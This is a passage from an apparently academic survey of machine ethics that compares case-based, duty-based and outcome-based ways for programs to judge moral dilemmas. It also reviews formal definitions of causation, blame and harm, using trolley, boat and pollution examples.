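The program ignores facts below a cutoff. With a cutoff of one half, it discards the bomb and the rails and keeps the causal structure. In the experiment, searching these generalisations worked as well as aligning the new dilemma with every case. Searching separate cases became less reliable once the library contained many that were easy to confuse.

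The program still needs rules to derive the facts it compares, namely whether each option violates a protected value, how many people it affects, whether it is an action or an omission, whether it prevents a bad outcome, and whether the harm is the means of preventing it. Blass and Forbus suggest that a program might eventually learn these facts from cases too.

Blass and Forbus also point out, correctly, that their program followed the doctrine of double effect without anyone stating it as a rule. This is a smaller achievement than it sounds, because the rules had already determined whether the harm was a means, and each solved case came with a justification that listed this fact. The program only had to learn which verdict to give when the harm was a means and which to give when it was not. Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary because all eight of their cases were about double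 effect.

### Learning when one duty overrides another

A machine can also learn a rule from judged cases. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (2006), Anderson, Anderson and Armen start from the philosopher W. D. Ross's view that people have several duties, each of which a stronger duty can override. Ross relied on intuition to decide which duty is stronger in a given case. The researchers wanted a program, MedEthEx, to learn this from experts' verdicts.

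MedEthEx advises a doctor whose patient refuses a recommended treatment. The doctor can accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. An ethicist scores both options on three duties, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. The duties are to prevent harm, to improve the patient's life and to respect the patient's autonomy. The program subtracts the scores of the worse option from those of the better one. It learned from four cases:

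| Why the patient refuses | Better option | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-held religious beliefs forbid a life-saving antibiotic | accept | −4 | −4 | +3 |
| He believes false rumours about a drug that would ease some symptoms | accept | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| He has convinced himself that he has no cancer, though chemotherapy would give him a few more months | try again | +2 | +2 | −2 |
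| He has resigned himself to being an outcast because of a facial growth that safe surgery would remove | try again | 0 | +4 | −2 |

Anderson and colleagues say that fixed weights cannot express how the duties interact, and two of the cases show this. Let h, b and a be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. The religious refusal requires 3a > 4h + 4b. The cancer case requires 2h + 2b > 2a, so 4h + 4b > 4a. Together these give 3a > 4a, which is impossible if autonomy has a positive weight.

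MedEthEx instead uses inductive logic programming, which searches for rules that cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. *Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) illustrates the search with a customer-service chatbot. A trainer marks an answer as unethical because it promotes a product, without evidence, as a healthy way to lose weight. The program's first rule is that every answer is unethical. After the trainer approves an answer that has supporting evidence, the program narrows the rule to answers without such evidence.

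From the four medical cases and their reversals, MedEthEx learned that one option is preferable to another if its differences satisfy at least one of these lines:

```
A.  autonomy ≥ 3
B.  harm ≥ −1   and  benefit ≥ −3  and  autonomy ≥ −1
C.  harm ≥ 1    and  autonomy ≥ −2
D.  benefit ≥ 3 and  autonomy ≥ −2
```

In words, the doctor should try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause harm or deprive the patient of a large benefit. For example, a new patient's confused refusal would lead to severe harm, with no other benefit at stake. Trying again differs from accepting by 4, 0 and −2, which satisfies line C, so the doctor should try again. The four lines are enough to decide all 18 cases that can arise in this dilemma.

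Outside this dilemma, the rule can rank an option above one that Pareto-dominates it. If one option is a single step worse than another on all three duties, its differences are −1, −1 and −1, which satisfy line B, so the rule ranks it higher. The rule also ranks the better option above the worse one, so it contradicts itself. The medical dilemma avoids this problem only because its two options always differ by at least 2 on autonomy. Anderson and colleagues treat the learned rule as provisional, and a counterexample would make the program narrow line B.

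Later systems extended the approach to other dilemmas. EthEl, which Dyoub and colleagues describe, applies it to reminding elderly patients to take their medication. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018) used principles drawn from cases to guide a simulated and a real eldercare robot. METHAD, a medical ethics adviser, instead applies machine learning to a causal graph whose nodes include features of the medical case.

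### Estimating the weights of reasons

Weights become more workable if some considerations can change the weight of others. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, give the example of someone who can eat a piece of cake or give it to a niece:

| Consideration | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The agent promised their mother to eat the cake | supports eating | 2 |
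| The agent would enjoy it | supports eating | 2 |
| The niece is hungry | supports giving | 3 |
| The niece would enjoy it | supports giving | 2 |
| The niece stole a toy | opposes giving | 3 |
| The niece regrets the theft | weakens the theft as a reason | 2 |
| The mother releases the agent from the promise | cancels the promise | 3 |

Under the simplest formula, the niece's regret reduces the weight of the theft from 3 to 1, and the release reduces the weight of the promise to 0. Eating the cake then scores 2 and giving it away scores 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, so the agent must give it to the niece. Without the release, both options score 4 and the agent may do either. Without the release or the regret, giving scores 2 and eating still scores 4, so the agent must eat the cake.

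The researchers made up these weights, but a program can estimate them from judged cases if someone supplies the considerations and the links between them. The program keeps ten sets of weights and scores each set by how many cases it gets right. It then recombines the better sets, changes some weights at random, and repeats the process for 100 rounds. With 50 considerations and 200 training cases, the program used the estimated weights to pick the correct options in about 90% of new cases.

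Much of this accuracy came from the links. When Alcaraz and colleagues gave every consideration the same weight, the program was still right in 62% to 73% of cases, depending on the formula. They had also generated all the cases from a model of the same kind, so the test shows that the program can recover weights where they exist, but not that people's moral judgments follow such weights. More encouragingly, accuracy barely fell when they gave about 40% of the training cases random answers. Inductive logic programming, by contrast, needs consistent examples, which real judges may not provide.

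### Biased libraries and unfamiliar structures

The main advantage of cases is that nobody has to write a complete set of rules. In one of Dehghani's experiments, the rules failed on four of twelve dilemmas. In one of the four, about Israeli settlements, the program had no rule for inferring that Israelis might treat the land as a protected value. Analogy gave the right answer in three of the four, using, for example, a case about a nature preserve.

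Different communities can also supply different cases. Dehghani put the convoy dilemma to people in Iran, and 79% of those who held human life as a protected value chose to divert the convoy. The usual choice in the original study was not to divert it. Many of the Iranians explained that sacrificing a few lives to save more was justified. Dehghani modelled this by adding a rule, but a library of cases judged by Iranians could serve the same purpose.

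Blass and Forbus would let individuals differ too. They imagine a self-driving car that must either hit a child who has run into the road or drive off a cliff and kill its passenger. Because decent people disagree about this, Blass and Forbus argue that the car should do what its passenger would have done, unless the passenger is a criminal or a psychopath. But the child has as much at stake as the passenger and no influence over which cases the car learned from.

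A library can also be biased unintentionally. Blass and Forbus tested eight dilemmas from their collection. They left out the rest, which all had "do nothing" as the accepted answer, because a program could have scored well on them by chance. A program with only the omitted dilemmas as precedents would recommend doing nothing in every case it could match. MoralDM adds to the problem by counting analogies, because a common type of case can outnumber a rare one.

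Defenders can reply that anyone can inspect a precedent and challenge it, which is much harder with a bias hidden in a neural network. *GENETH*, a paper on a more general successor to MedEthEx, recommends basing principles on a consensus of ethicists that remains open to revision. Requiring consensus makes the library more trustworthy but also smaller. Anderson and colleagues accept that a program can learn only where experts agree, and would leave the remaining decisions to the human user.

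If no stored case has the right structure, the program has no earlier judgment to apply to the new dilemma. MoralDM's analogy module failed on the torpedo case for this reason. A program that advises a person can reasonably give no verdict, because the person can take over. When a program is driving a car, there is no time to consult anyone. Doing nothing is itself an option in these dilemmas, so a program without a verdict may choose it by default.

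A false match is more dangerous than no match. A life-saving amputation has the same equations as the push, so if the library contains the push but no surgery, the program could forbid the amputation. The consistency check would not catch this mistake, because the harm is a means in both cases. Adding a judged amputation to the library would help only if the encoding also recorded who is harmed and who benefits. Otherwise the program would have two precedents with the same structure and opposite verdicts.

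## The case for reasoning from duties and reasons instead of outcomes

A life-saving amputation and the push off the bridge can be encoded with the same equations, although only the patient has agreed to what happens. Deontologists, who judge choices by moral norms such as duties, think such differences are common. On their view, an act is often wrong because it breaks a promise, violates a right or lacks consent, and an encoding that starts from deaths and survivals leaves these facts out.

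Listing broken duties as bad outcomes does not fully capture how duties work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) explains that most deontologists think each person must obey a moral norm, not maximise how often people obey it. A program that treated broken promises as bad outcomes would break one promise to prevent two others from being broken. Many duties also belong to particular people, such as a parent's duty to their own child, which a stranger does not share.

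### Equal deaths and one promise

Suppose Ana drops a diver, Ben, at a reef and promises to fetch him at noon. At noon a stranger calls for help from a sandbank in the other direction. Ana can reach only one of them in time, and the other will drown.

```
a1  fetch Ben              a2  fetch the stranger

c1 := not a1               Ben drowns
c2 := not a2               the stranger drowns

c1  -1     not c1  +1      c2  -1     not c2  +1
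```

Each option saves one person and loses one, for a total of 0, so the utilitarian principle permits both. The Pareto principle also permits both, because neither option dominates the other. The two options also have the same causal structure. Whichever person Ana fetches, she intends only a rescue, and the other person's death is not a means to it. The HERA formula for double effect therefore gives the same verdict on both.

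Most people would say that Ana should fetch Ben because she promised. None of the three rules can produce this answer, because the encoding leaves out the promise. If the stranger also has a bag worth saving, the utilitarian principle wrongly requires Ana to abandon Ben. If the bag belongs to Ben, the principle requires her to fetch him, but for the wrong reason. A program that fetches Ben for the sake of his bag will leave him behind when he has no bag.

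### Judging the act together with its reasons

A program can evaluate an agent's reasons along with the act. *Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) encodes an action plan, which pairs an act with the reasons the agent takes to justify it. A plan passes the paper's main test if the agent could rationally believe that everyone with these reasons might act the same way while the reasons still applied.

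A shoplifter who takes a watch because he wants it and can get away with it fails this test. If everyone with these reasons stole, shops would install security and he could no longer get away with it. An ambulance driver who uses the siren merely to arrive sooner also fails, because other drivers would ignore sirens if ambulances used them on every trip. A driver who uses the siren only in emergencies would presumably pass. The two drivers could make the same trip with the same effects, but only one would have an acceptable plan.

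Outcomes still play a part. Facts about how people would react determine whether a plan passes, and the agent must choose the passing plan with the highest total utility. A plan must also respect autonomy, which means it must not conflict with another person's ethical plans without that person's informed consent.

An example by Kim and colleagues shows a weakness in the autonomy test. A pedestrian runs in front of a car while another car follows closely behind. Braking passes the test because the driver can believe that the car behind might stop in time, even if this is improbable. Not braking fails because the pedestrian would certainly be hurt. This verdict is sensible, but the test would give the same one if braking had a 99% chance of killing five people in the car behind.

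### How GRACE derives permitted types of action

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, propose a more complete architecture. They object that most AI systems mix the pursuit of goals with moral constraints in a single function, so nobody can inspect or challenge the moral part separately. GRACE, short for Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt, wraps an existing AI agent in separate modules:

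- The Moral Module works out which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, picks a specific action that serves its goals.
- The Guard blocks the action if it does not belong to a permitted type.

A Moral Advisor outside the system, such as a human overseer or a committee of experts, corrects mistakes.

A type of action is a description, like "report a risk of harm", that covers many specific actions, such as dialling a particular number. Jahn and colleagues use types because moral reasons apply to acts described in this way, not to individual keystrokes.

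In GRACE, a normative reason is a fact that counts for or against a course of action. The Moral Module stores reasons as defaults, following the philosopher John Horty. A default is a rule that holds unless something defeats it, and a priority order determines which default wins in a conflict. In the main example, an AI therapist starts with d1 and d2 and learns d3 later:

```
d1   X is sensitive data      ->  protect X
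d2   the patient wishes X     ->  follow the wish
d3   harm X is foreseeable    ->  report the risk

Priority:   d2 over d1,   d3 over d1
```

A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Default d1 applies because the patient's location is sensitive, but d2 does not because the patient has made no request. The only permitted type of action is therefore to protect the location, and the therapist does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that the therapist should have reported a foreseeable risk. The Moral Module then adds a new default, d3, and ranks it above d1, the only default that applied in this case.

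Later a patient sends the same message and asks the therapist not to intervene. All three defaults now apply:

| Conflict | Priority | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the location or report the risk | d3 over d1 | reporting wins |
| Follow the wish or report the risk | none | both remain permitted |

The Decision-Making Module may therefore either report the risk or respect the wish. If it chooses to report, the Guard can still block a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

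In this example, the hardest moral choice falls to the module that pursues the agent's own goals, although GRACE was meant to separate moral decisions from those goals. Jahn and colleagues see an advantage in this, because that module can estimate how serious the risk is. The Moral Advisor could supply the missing priority afterwards, but that might be too late for the patient. Jahn and colleagues have built two proofs of concept, one for reinforcement learning and one for language models. They have yet to test how reliably the full architecture follows its norms or how well it learns from real overseers.

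The same method handles Ana's promise if the program has a default to rescue people in danger and a higher-ranked default to keep promises. Rescuing the stranger conflicts with the higher-ranked default, so the program permits only fetching Ben and can give the promise as its reason. But it would still require fetching Ben if a hundred strangers were on the sandbank, so a fixed priority order has the same fault as lexical priority among outcomes.

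Horty's framework offers a partial remedy. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, distinguishes fixed priorities from variable ones, which can depend on reasons. A large number of people in danger could then be a reason to rank rescue above the promise, but someone would have to decide how many people are enough. Weighted reasons, like those in the cake example, would avoid a sharp cutoff but require numbers again.

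Exceptions are also hard to list in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes an assistant that may decline unsolicited media requests until one comes from a journalist who is also a long-standing collaborator. The paper argues that the same fact can be a reason in one case and defeat a reason in another, and that no further rule settles which. If so, a program needs continuing correction, however carefully someone writes its first defaults.

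### Deriving new reasons from a causal graph

Nobody can write down every reason by hand. Muskalla (2025), in *Causal Anticipation for Reason-Based AI Alignment*, uses a causal graph to derive some of them. A causal normative model combines structural equations with rules that link events to actions. In the main example, a weak dam threatens a village:

```
W                    the dam shows structural weakness
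B := W and U         the dam bursts (U: other factors)
D := B               the villagers are in danger

Given rule           D  ->  rescue the villagers
Derived rule         W  ->  reinforce the dam
```

With only the given rule, a program would wait until the dam had burst. Muskalla's method derives the second rule from the first if three conditions hold:

1. The weakness causes the danger. If the program sets W to false, the dam does not burst and the villagers are safe.
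2. Reinforcing the dam prevents the danger. If the program keeps W true but adds the repair, the villagers are again safe.
3. The action in the given rule aims to end the danger. Once someone has rescued the villagers, they are no longer in danger.

Without the second condition, the weakness would also be a reason to go fishing. The third condition prevents a subtler mistake. A self-driving car may have a rule to slow down when children are nearby, but this should not give it a reason to keep children away. The purpose of slowing down is not to make the children leave, so the program derives no rule for keeping them away.

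The model combines the two approaches. Its graph represents what leads to what, as in the outcome-based encodings, but the villagers' danger has no numerical value. The danger matters only because a rule makes it a reason to act.

The derived reasons still need a check on harmful means. Suppose the agent could also save the village by diverting the river through a campsite, which would kill a camper. Diverting the river meets all three conditions, so the dam's weakness becomes a reason to do it. Muskalla points out that other reasons can outweigh or defeat a derived reason, but leaves open how to build this into the model. The model also assumes that the graph is correct and that causes determine their effects with certainty.

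### Turning duties into outcomes

Consequentialists can reply that an outcome may include the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls this a broad view of outcomes, and the philosopher A. C. Ewing used it to hold that breaking a promise is bad in itself. Ana's encoding then needs only one more line:

```
p := a2        Ana breaks her promise        p  -1
```

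Fetching Ben still totals 0, but fetching the stranger now totals −1, so the utilitarian principle requires Ana to fetch Ben. With a score, the number of people she can save also matters. If two strangers are on the sandbank, fetching them totals 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 and fetching Ben totals 1 − 2 = −1, so Ana should break her promise. With a penalty of 5, she should break it only if there are at least four strangers. Most people think that enough lives can outweigh a promise, so a finite score works better here than a fixed priority.

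Scores also help with uncertainty. If Ana is only 60% sure that she made the promise, a program can multiply the penalty by 0.6, whereas a simple default either applies or does not. The philosopher Seth Lazar rewrites duties as outcomes so that he can apply decision theory to them. The ability to handle uncertainty is the best argument for the reply in machine ethics, since a robot rarely knows all the relevant facts.

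A finite penalty cannot represent an absolute duty, because saving enough lives outweighs it, as with a fixed penalty for pushing the man. No number of lives outweighs an infinite penalty for killing, but a program that used such a penalty would score one killing the same as ten. The problem is worse with probabilities, because if every option carries some small chance of a killing, every option has an expected total of minus infinity. All the options then tie, and the utilitarian principle permits all of them.

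The score must also depend on who acts. Suppose nobody is in danger, but two other skippers will break their promises unless Ana breaks hers. Keeping her promise then scores −2 and breaking it scores −1, so the program requires her to break it. An encoder can prevent this by counting only Ana's own promises. But if breaking one promise today would stop her from breaking two tomorrow, the program again requires her to break one today. So the penalty has to apply only to what she does now.

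At that point the penalty is a score on the act. HERA can represent such scores, but its utilitarian formula leaves them out, and its double effect formula forbids any act with a negative score, whatever is at stake. Neither formula can represent a duty that only a strong enough reason can override, so HERA would need another rule that adds the act's score to the total.

Scores that depend on the agent also make an encoding harder to share. A second boat at the scene, whose skipper promised nothing, would need different values for the same two deaths. Emet notes in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* that such scores give up the impartiality that attracts many people to consequentialism. Defenders answer that people have a special responsibility for their own acts. *Consequentializing Constraints* argues that agent-relative consequentialism accommodates moral constraints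 better than the standard deontological view.

One general way to turn a moral theory into a ranking of outcomes is to rank the outcome of each act the theory permits above the outcomes of the acts it forbids. The ranking reproduces the theory's verdicts, but only because someone already knew them. Giving a program such a ranking is close to storing the right answers in it, which Berreby and colleagues wanted to avoid.

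The recipe also fails if a theory forbids every option. A consistent ranking of a finite set of outcomes always has at least one at the top, so the corresponding act is permissible. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, offer a more general format, in which the morally relevant factors can be consequences, duties or reasons, and scores are only a special case. In their example, a website must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child:

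| Factor | Remove it | Keep it |
|---|---|---|
| It shows a naked child | + | − |
| It is in the public domain | neutral | + |
| It is a historical document | − | + |

Only keeping the photograph is permissible if an option needs two plus signs, but neither option is permissible if a single minus sign rules an option out. A list of reasons therefore does not settle the case without a rule for combining them. Some consequentialists reply that a theory that forbids every option is implausible.

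A ranking that always gives the right verdict may still give the wrong explanation. The philosopher W. D. Ross argued that broken promises are bad only because it is wrong to break a promise, so their badness cannot explain why breaking one is wrong. Consequentialists answer that reasons to act come from reasons to prefer some outcomes to others. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* concludes that none of the arguments for rewriting duties as outcomes seriously threatens a committed non-consequentialist. A designer can leave this dispute open if the robot only has to give verdicts. If it also has to justify itself to Ben, it should mention the promise instead of a difference of one point.

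### Are trolley cases a good basis?

Critics also object to the test cases. The World Economic Forum's *Why we have the ethics of self-driving cars all wrong* (2018) points out that trolley cases let philosophers set aside empirical questions, such as whether the trolley could stop in time. A real car has to deal with those questions. Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, argues that, with the limited information a car would have, braking in a straight line is always less risky than swerving. If that is right, the car does not need to compare the people on each side. Brookings' *The folly of trolleys* adds that focusing on trolley cases distracts from more important design choices.

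Nyholm (2023) reports further objections in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. The design scholar Nassim JafariNaimi argues that real ethical situations are deeply uncertain and have effects far beyond the immediate outcome, so a principle that solves a trolley case may fail in a similar real one. The philosopher John Harris objects to basing life-and-death decisions on people's quick reactions to cartoons.

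Defenders of trolley cases accept many of these differences but deny that they make the cases irrelevant. *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* considers the objections that trolley cases leave out legal liability and treat outcomes as certain, but denies that these justify what it calls "Trolley Pessimism". Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejects four arguments against using the cases, including the argument that such dilemmas will never happen. Nyholm thinks the comparison helps even where it fails, because finding the differences clarifies what matters on real roads. Almost any comparison could help in that way, so this is a weak defence of trolley cases in particular.

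Trolley cases are easier to defend as tests of a program. They have two options and certain outcomes, so a reader can check every step by hand, and a rule that fails in a case with six people probably won't be reliable in traffic. But passing them is only weak evidence that a program will do well in traffic, where it must also estimate risks and find its own options. The standard cases also leave out most of what deontologists care about. The bystander has made no promises to anyone on the tracks, so a program that ignores promises could pass every test and still leave Ben at the reef.

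## What counts as causing a death

Any rule that treats causing a death differently from letting one happen needs a definition of cause, and researchers in machine ethics use several conflicting definitions. In the boat case, the crew throws the heaviest passenger into the sea and he drowns. Most people would say the crew caused his death, even if they think it did the right thing. But in the causal agency model of the case, throwing him overboard does not cause his death, because he would have drowned with the others if the crew had done nothing.

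Accounts of causation differ mainly over overdetermination, where another factor would have been enough to produce the same effect. The legal scholar Richard Wright distinguished two forms. In pre-emption, one factor takes effect before the other can, and in duplication both take effect together. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues, 2022) points out that such cases are common in real life, for example in pollution and economic loss, but work in machine ethics has mostly avoided them.

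### The but-for test

In HERA, Lindner and colleagues test a possible but-for cause by setting it to false, leaving the other equations unchanged and checking whether the effect disappears.

The boat case has the same equations as a well-known puzzle about causation. In the puzzle, Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and shatters it. Billy has another rock ready and would have thrown it if Suzy had not.

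```
Boat                                Bottle

a1              he is overboard     s               Suzy throws
c1 := not a1    the boat sinks      b := not s      Billy throws
c2 := a1 or c1  he dies             x := s or b     the bottle breaks
```

If the program sets a1 to false, the boat sinks and the passenger still dies. If it sets s to false, Billy throws and the bottle still breaks. So neither act is a but-for cause of the outcome. Berreby and colleagues reject this conclusion for the bottle, because Suzy is surely responsible for breaking it whatever Billy wanted to do. Since the two cases have matching equations, anyone who agrees with Berreby and colleagues about the bottle has the same reason to reject the conclusion for the boat.

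Lindner and colleagues mention more elaborate definitions but did not need them for their purposes. The best known is by the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. Under their definition, the program may hold some variables at their actual values while it sets the suspected cause to false. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) applies this definition to the bottle. Billy did not actually throw, so the program keeps b false. The bottle then survives if Suzy does not throw, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, the boat did not actually sink, so the program can keep c1 false. The passenger then survives unless the crew throws him overboard, so throwing him caused his death.

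Sarmiento and colleagues object that this involves imagining something the equations rule out, since Billy always throws when Suzy does not. They quote Halpern, who admits that he is "sort of violating the way the world works."

### Tracing what actually happened

The event-calculus program by Berreby and colleagues does not imagine the cause away. Its consequence relation is a production test, which counts an event as a cause if it actually brought the effect about. The rule that links an event to a fact is:

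```
Fact F is a consequence of event E if
   E has F among its effects, E occurs at time t,
   and F holds at time t + 1
```

Suzy throws a rock at a bottle and breaks it. Billy would have broken it with his own rock if she had held back, but he never throws, so Suzy's throw is the cause. In the boat case, the passenger is thrown overboard and drowns while the boat stays afloat, so throwing him overboard caused his death.

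### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Wright proposed the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together sufficient for the effect, but would not have been sufficient without it. A condition can therefore be a cause even if the effect would have happened without it.

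The NESS test develops David Hume's 1748 definition of a cause as something that is always followed by the same kind of effect. The but-for test develops his restatement of that definition, in which a cause is something without which the effect would never have existed.

Sarmiento and colleagues formalise the NESS test for a language of events and facts. They write the condition for an effect as a list of alternatives, each of which is sufficient:

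```
Event e is a direct NESS cause of condition P at time u
if and only if some alternative in P holds at u and
contains a fact f such that

   1. f was false just before e
   2. e made f true
   3. f stayed true until u
```

If e was an automatic event, the program then looks for the causes of whatever triggered it, and continues backwards until it reaches actions that somebody chose.

The main example is about pollution. A village gets its drinking water from a river fed by a lake, and its water plant fails if pollution in the lake reaches a threshold. One factory on the lake makes speakers and another makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory's wastewater normally goes through a treatment plant, but that plant is broken. Either factory's wastewater alone is enough to reach the threshold.

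Suppose both factories start production at the same time:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Both factories start production |
| 1 | Wastewater from both flows into the lake |
| 2 | Pollution is at the threshold and the water plant fails |
| 3 | The village has no drinking water |

Wastewater from the speaker factory can trigger the discharge into the lake, and so can wastewater from the medicine factory combined with a broken treatment plant. Both conditions hold at time 1, so both factories caused the village to lose its water. Under the but-for test, neither factory is a cause, because the village would still have lost its water if only one of them had released wastewater.

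Now suppose the speaker factory starts a few hours earlier. The lake has already reached the threshold when the medicine factory's wastewater arrives, so the second discharge cannot bring it there. The chain from the medicine factory stops at that point, and only the speaker factory is a NESS cause.

The idea behind the production test leads to the same answer, but the rules Berreby and colleagues published do not. Suppose each factory has its own discharge event, with "the lake is at the threshold" as its effect. The later discharge occurs and the lake is at the threshold afterwards, so the rules count that discharge as a cause. Unlike the first NESS condition, they do not require the effect to have been false beforehand.

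| Case | But-for | Halpern–Pearl | Production, as printed | NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat: does throwing him cause his death? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Bottle: does Suzy's throw break it? | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Factories in sequence: who causes the loss? | neither | speaker factory | both | speaker factory |
| Factories at once: who causes the loss? | neither | the two jointly | both | both |

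For the factories in sequence, the Halpern–Pearl answer requires a variable for whose wastewater took the lake to the threshold.

An earlier event does not always pre-empt a later one under the NESS test. In another example by Sarmiento and colleagues, several people control an electric circuit with a person strapped into it. One closes a switch. Later, another closes a parallel switch just as a third turns on the power. Either switch would complete the circuit, and both are closed when the current flows, so all three actions are causes of the shock. Following Wright, Sarmiento and colleagues argue that the order may affect how responsible each person is, but not who caused the shock, though some people may feel that only the earlier switch should count.

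### What the proof covers

Sarmiento and colleagues translated their definition into answer set programming and proved the translation sound and complete, meaning that the program reports as causes all the events that meet the definition and no others.

The proof assumes that time passes in discrete steps, that the effects of every event are certain, and that the list of alternatives has no redundant entries. If an encoder wrote the trigger as "speaker wastewater, or speaker wastewater and rain", the program would report rain as a cause, although the definition excludes it because the wastewater is sufficient alone. The proof guarantees that the program applies the NESS test correctly, but it cannot establish that the test is the right account of causation.

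The program also cannot yet recognise a rescue. The NESS cause of a fact is the last event that made it true. The five people were already alive before the bystander threw the switch, so throwing it did not make it true that they are alive. A program that relied on the NESS test alone would attribute the death on the side track to the bystander, but not the survival of the five. Sarmiento and colleagues plan to add a relation for prevention.

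Berreby and colleagues already have such a relation, but it reintroduces the but-for idea, because an event prevents a collision only if the collision would otherwise have happened. The two-factory problem therefore arises for rescuers as well as polluters. If one person diverts the trolley while another pulls the five off the track, neither prevents the collision, because the other's action alone would have been enough to avoid it.

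### Comparing the world before and after

A program can avoid defining causes if it compares the world before and after an action and attributes every change to that action. This works as long as nobody else does anything. Sarmiento and colleagues describe a trolley case in which a hitman shoots one of the people on the tracks before the trolley changes course. The program would attribute this death to the bystander at the switch.

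The mistake may be harmless for a rule that adds up outcomes, because the hitman's victim is dead under both options, but it matters for a rule against causing death. If the side track is empty, the bystander can throw the switch and save everyone the hitman has not shot, but the program would classify throwing it as a killing.

All the tests above give the correct result that the bystander did not cause the shooting. But if the victim was on the main track and the bystander did nothing, the but-for test also implies that the hitman did not cause the death, since the trolley would have killed the victim moments later.

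Another shortcut is to encode the deaths as built-in effects of the action. Sarmiento and colleagues object that this makes throwing a switch equivalent to shooting someone. They recommend deriving the deaths from the trolley's path, as Berreby's program does.

### Degrees of blame

These tests say only whether an act was a cause, but agents usually have to act on probabilities. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define a degree of blameworthiness between 0 and 1 for each outcome of an action:

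```
blame  =  [ P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | alternative) ]
          × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N
```

A negative difference in either part counts as zero. If there are several alternatives, the program uses the one that gives the highest blame. N is larger than the cost of any action, and a larger N makes costs matter less.

In one example, six people die if the agent leaves a lever alone. If the agent pulls it, five of them still die, but the sixth has only a 0.2 probability of dying. If pulling the lever has no downside, leaving it alone carries no blame for the five deaths (1 − 1 = 0) and a blame of 0.8 for the sixth (1 − 0.2).

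The cost term reduces the blame on people like Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If that cost is 9 and N is 10, Bob's blame for Tom's death falls from 1 to 0.1. The formula can also use probabilities other than the agent's own. For a doctor who has not read the warning about a drug, it can use the probabilities the doctor would have had after reading the warning.

Blame adds degrees to a comparison of options but does not determine which to choose. Throwing the switch carries a blame of 1 for one death, and refraining carries a blame of 1 for five deaths, so a program still needs a rule for weighing them. The bystander who throws the switch is fully blameworthy for the death on the side track even though nobody intended it, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention separately from blame. Hammond and Belle (2018), who build on the formula in *Deep Tractable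 Probabilistic Models for Moral Responsibility*, acknowledge that it implicitly takes a consequentialist view of blame.

The formula also has the same weakness as the but-for test. The heaviest passenger is certain to die whatever the crew does, so the formula assigns no blame for throwing him overboard. If the boat had a 10% chance of staying afloat with him aboard, the blame would be 0.1. When both factories start at once, and each is certain that the other will pollute the lake, neither is to blame. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner notice the same problem with a large group of fishermen who together exhaust the fish stocks. They suggest treating the group as a single agent, which would be almost fully to blame, but they leave open how to divide the blame among its members.

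### Harm compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure how much worse off an action leaves someone than a default action would have. Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, so a program that compares only survival rates would rate them equally.

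| | Survive | Saved by treatment | Killed by treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment (default) | 0.5 | – | – |
| Cures 60%, otherwise no effect | 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0 |
| Cures 80%, kills 20% | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 |

The last column is the expected harm, which includes only deaths of patients who would have survived without treatment. These are half of the 20% of patients that the second treatment kills. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, here 0.3 for both treatments. They then subtract the harm again from the expected utility, multiplied by a chosen weight. With a weight of 1, the first treatment scores 0.8 and the second 0.7, so the program picks the first, as doctors would. In a model of doses of the drug aripiprazole, they found that a lower dose could reduce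 expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%.

We can apply the same penalty to the switch case by adding up the harm to each person, with refraining as the default. Throwing the switch harms one person and benefits five, so the bystander should throw it as long as the weight is below 4. The push has the same harms and benefits, so this measure treats the two cases the same. It also counts no harm to the heaviest passenger when he is thrown overboard, because he would have died anyway.

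Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, disagree about cases of this kind. In one of their examples, a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake, just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. They think the drone clearly harmed the refugees. Under their definition, an action harms someone if two conditions hold:

1. The person ends up below a default level of well-being.
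2. The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one, in the Halpern–Pearl sense of cause.

If the default is staying alive, throwing the heaviest passenger overboard harms him, while keeping him aboard harms the other three. Keeping him aboard does not harm him, since throwing him overboard would also have killed him. The definition therefore makes the boat case a choice between harming one person and harming three.

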